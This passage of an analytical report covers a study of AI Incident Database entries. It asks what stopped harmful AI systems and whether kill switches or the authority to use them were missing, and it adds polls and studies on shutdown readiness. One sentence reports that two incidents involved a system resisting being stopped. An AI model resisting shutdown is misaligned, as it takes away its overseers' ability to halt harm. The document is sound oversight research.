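The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms compiled mainly from press reports. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version to develop a coding scheme. After he fixed the scheme, two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. He wrote the rules for settling their disagreements after looking at a preview of 200 incidents, and registered those rules before applying them to the full set.

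The coding first removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the rest, it recorded one of six outcomes:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6% |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 | 5% |
| A court order | 41 | 3% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 3% |
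| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 | 3% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80% |

Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016 was a private decision, made within a day of launch because Tay was producing racist and antisemitic posts. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The technical cutoff, closest to what people usually mean by a kill switch, was the rarest kind of stop.

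Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records no stop. He does record one for Uber, which suspended its tests after one of its self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Both companies acted after the injury and prevented further ones.

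A looser definition gives a very different figure. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 percent of 480 incidents from the same database, usually after the harm. They excluded scams and other deliberate misuse, and they searched the reports for keywords, so they could have counted recalls that somebody only demanded. The two results are still compatible, because companies often withdraw a harmful system eventually but seldom while the harm is going on.

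Perez also found that more autonomous systems were stopped more often: 18 percent of tools with no autonomy, 23 percent of systems that assisted a human decision, and 32 percent of agentic systems. His agentic group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous, but the data cannot separate these explanations. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

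### Authority or technology

For each incident, the coding also recorded whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez found no case in which it would have been impossible even in principle. The 972 incidents without a stop divide as follows:

- In 340 (35 percent), somebody had a stop available and did not use it.
- In 506 (52 percent), the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make someone else do so.
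- In 126 (13 percent), somebody would first have had to build the technology.

Perez uses COMPAS as an example of missing authority. Courts heard challenges to the risk scores but did not halt their use, and no other body suspended or withdrew the tool. His example of missing technology is a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in which Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

The balance between the two gaps depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system:

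| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Assigning stop authority therefore solves only part of the problem. The Tesla's driver had the authority to brake, and giving a manager at headquarters the same authority would not have helped. A company that runs robots among pedestrians has to build a system that detects people in time, because no human chain of command is fast enough.

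Somebody also had the authority to act in the 340 incidents where an available stop went unused. A clearer trigger, better information or protection from blame might have helped more than giving another person that authority.

Much of the missing authority is also not something a company can assign. Many of the 506 cases involve deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms, where Perez thinks the main thing missing is a legal duty to remove the material, which an insurer's table of powers would not create.

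The insurer's own closures would be hard to classify. The insurer could turn off the closing step, but there may be no law requiring it to. One coder might record that a stop was available but unused, while another might record that authority was missing. Claude and Codex coded this distinction differently in 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez counted the stop as available when no other rule applied.

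The evidence on software agents is especially thin. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Of the 51 physical harms linked to a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Chatbots are easy to turn off, so the missing technology was presumably a reliable way to recognise a dangerous conversation. Perez did not preregister this breakdown and describes it as exploratory.

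### How much weight the figures can bear

In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, and in 60 percent they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The adjustment for chance is large because in most incidents the system was not stopped. Two coders who guessed at random, but gave each answer as often as the models did, would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63 percent of the time. The models agreed about 80 percent of the time, which is 17 points above chance out of a possible 37, so kappa is about 0.46. Perez points out that kappa is known to understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the others.

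The share of incidents with no stop seems fairly reliable. It is 83 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and it rises to 86 percent if the disputed cases are decided the other way. But both models can be wrong even when they agree. Perez reread 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

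The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable, and Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it. The split also depends on a rule that counts harms from AI-generated content on platforms as missing authority. But the coding scheme also states that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

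Perez tested part of this with the 78 cases he had used the rule to settle because the models disagreed. Counting all 78 as technical would lower the share of cases missing authority from 80 to 68 percent. But the rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all of those as technical would lower the share to about 41 percent, and missing technology would become more common than missing authority.

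Moving all 249 would probably go too far, because a legal duty can limit some of this harm without a new invention. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Still, "mostly legal" is partly a result of how Perez classified deepfakes. That choice affects the finding about physical harms and agents much less, because deepfakes fall mainly into the other categories.

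The database mostly misses successful stops that drew no public attention. If an insurer turned off a faulty closing step after ten minutes, for example, no newspaper would report it. Some successful stops are included because the database accepts near harms. The 80 percent is therefore a share of publicly reported incidents, not the chance that a failing system will keep running. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that inconsistent definitions and reporting make incidents hard to compare.

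### What professionals know about their own systems

Press reports show little about how well organisations have prepared, but ISACA's poll offers more direct evidence. Its respondents work in IT audit and security and should know more than most employees, yet 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system and 20 percent did not know who would be responsible for harm. In the full results, released in May, 39 percent did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems (ISACA, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that only 20 percent had any such process, tested or not. The remaining 41 percent or so presumably said they had none.

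European respondents gave similar answers. ISACA (2026) polled 681 of them in February. Of these, 59 percent did not know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21 percent thought they could do it within half an hour.

A poll like this is good evidence of what people do not know, since a security manager who says they don't know how long a halt would take is unlikely to be mistaken about that. It is weaker evidence of how quickly systems can be halted. Of the respondents, 32 percent said they could halt a system within an hour, but only 12 percent had a regularly tested process, so at least 20 percent gave that estimate without regular testing. Some of those estimates may be right, but a drill could easily prove them wrong.

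The percentages are also shares of respondents, not organisations, and several respondents may work for the same employer. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and advertises them alongside the results, so it benefits if companies seem unprepared. The poll had no question about whether prepared organisations suffered less harm.

### Do named owners and tested switches reduce harm?

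Nobody appears to have published a study comparing harm before and after an organisation named an accountable owner for an AI system, or comparing organisations with and without a tested kill switch.

Mumtaz and colleagues compared 24 incidents that an organisation's own monitoring detected with 456 that came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. They classed 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's rule on monitoring systems after launch, and 5.3 percent of the others.

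The gap is partly circular. The study used how an incident was detected as one criterion for compliance with the monitoring rule, so an incident found through internal monitoring was bound to score well. The study also lists three limitations: the group of 24 is small, companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and problems fixed quietly never reach the database. It did not measure whether anyone suffered less harm.

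*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from the same database and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Many incidents involving large technology companies that had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for action came after incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes. But the study looked at whether outsiders could identify the company or person behind a system, which differs from a company naming one of its own staff and giving that person the power to act.

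In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 incident entries from three databases and sorted the reported responses into types, including feature restrictions, lawsuits, compensation and denials. They did not check whether anyone carried out the responses or whether harm fell afterwards, leaving both to future research. The survey by Smith and colleagues linked company AI policies with more testing and auditing, but it did not measure harm either.

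One study, IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, includes an outcome in money. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control*, the report associated identity and access management, which controls who and what can use a system, with breach costs about $226,000 below average. A company can use the same controls to cut off an agent. But IBM did not establish that the controls caused the lower costs, and breach costs are a poor guide to what a wrongly rejected applicant or claimant loses.

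The case for these measures therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on individual failures such as Knight Capital's. The reasoning is strong for harms that build up over time. If the insurer wrongly closes 150 complete files a day, stopping the system two days earlier spares 300 claimants. Nobody has measured how much sooner, if at all, a system would be stopped because an owner had been named or a drill held.

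A study of whether assigning an accountable owner helps would do better to measure the time between the first complaint and the halt, and the number of people affected in between, than to count incidents. A new owner who starts checking closed claims will find mistakes that nobody had recorded, so counting incidents could make a helpful policy look harmful. Governments may be well placed to collect this data. Australian agencies have to register an accountable owner for each AI use case, and if some do so earlier than others, researchers could compare how quickly each group stops a faulty system.
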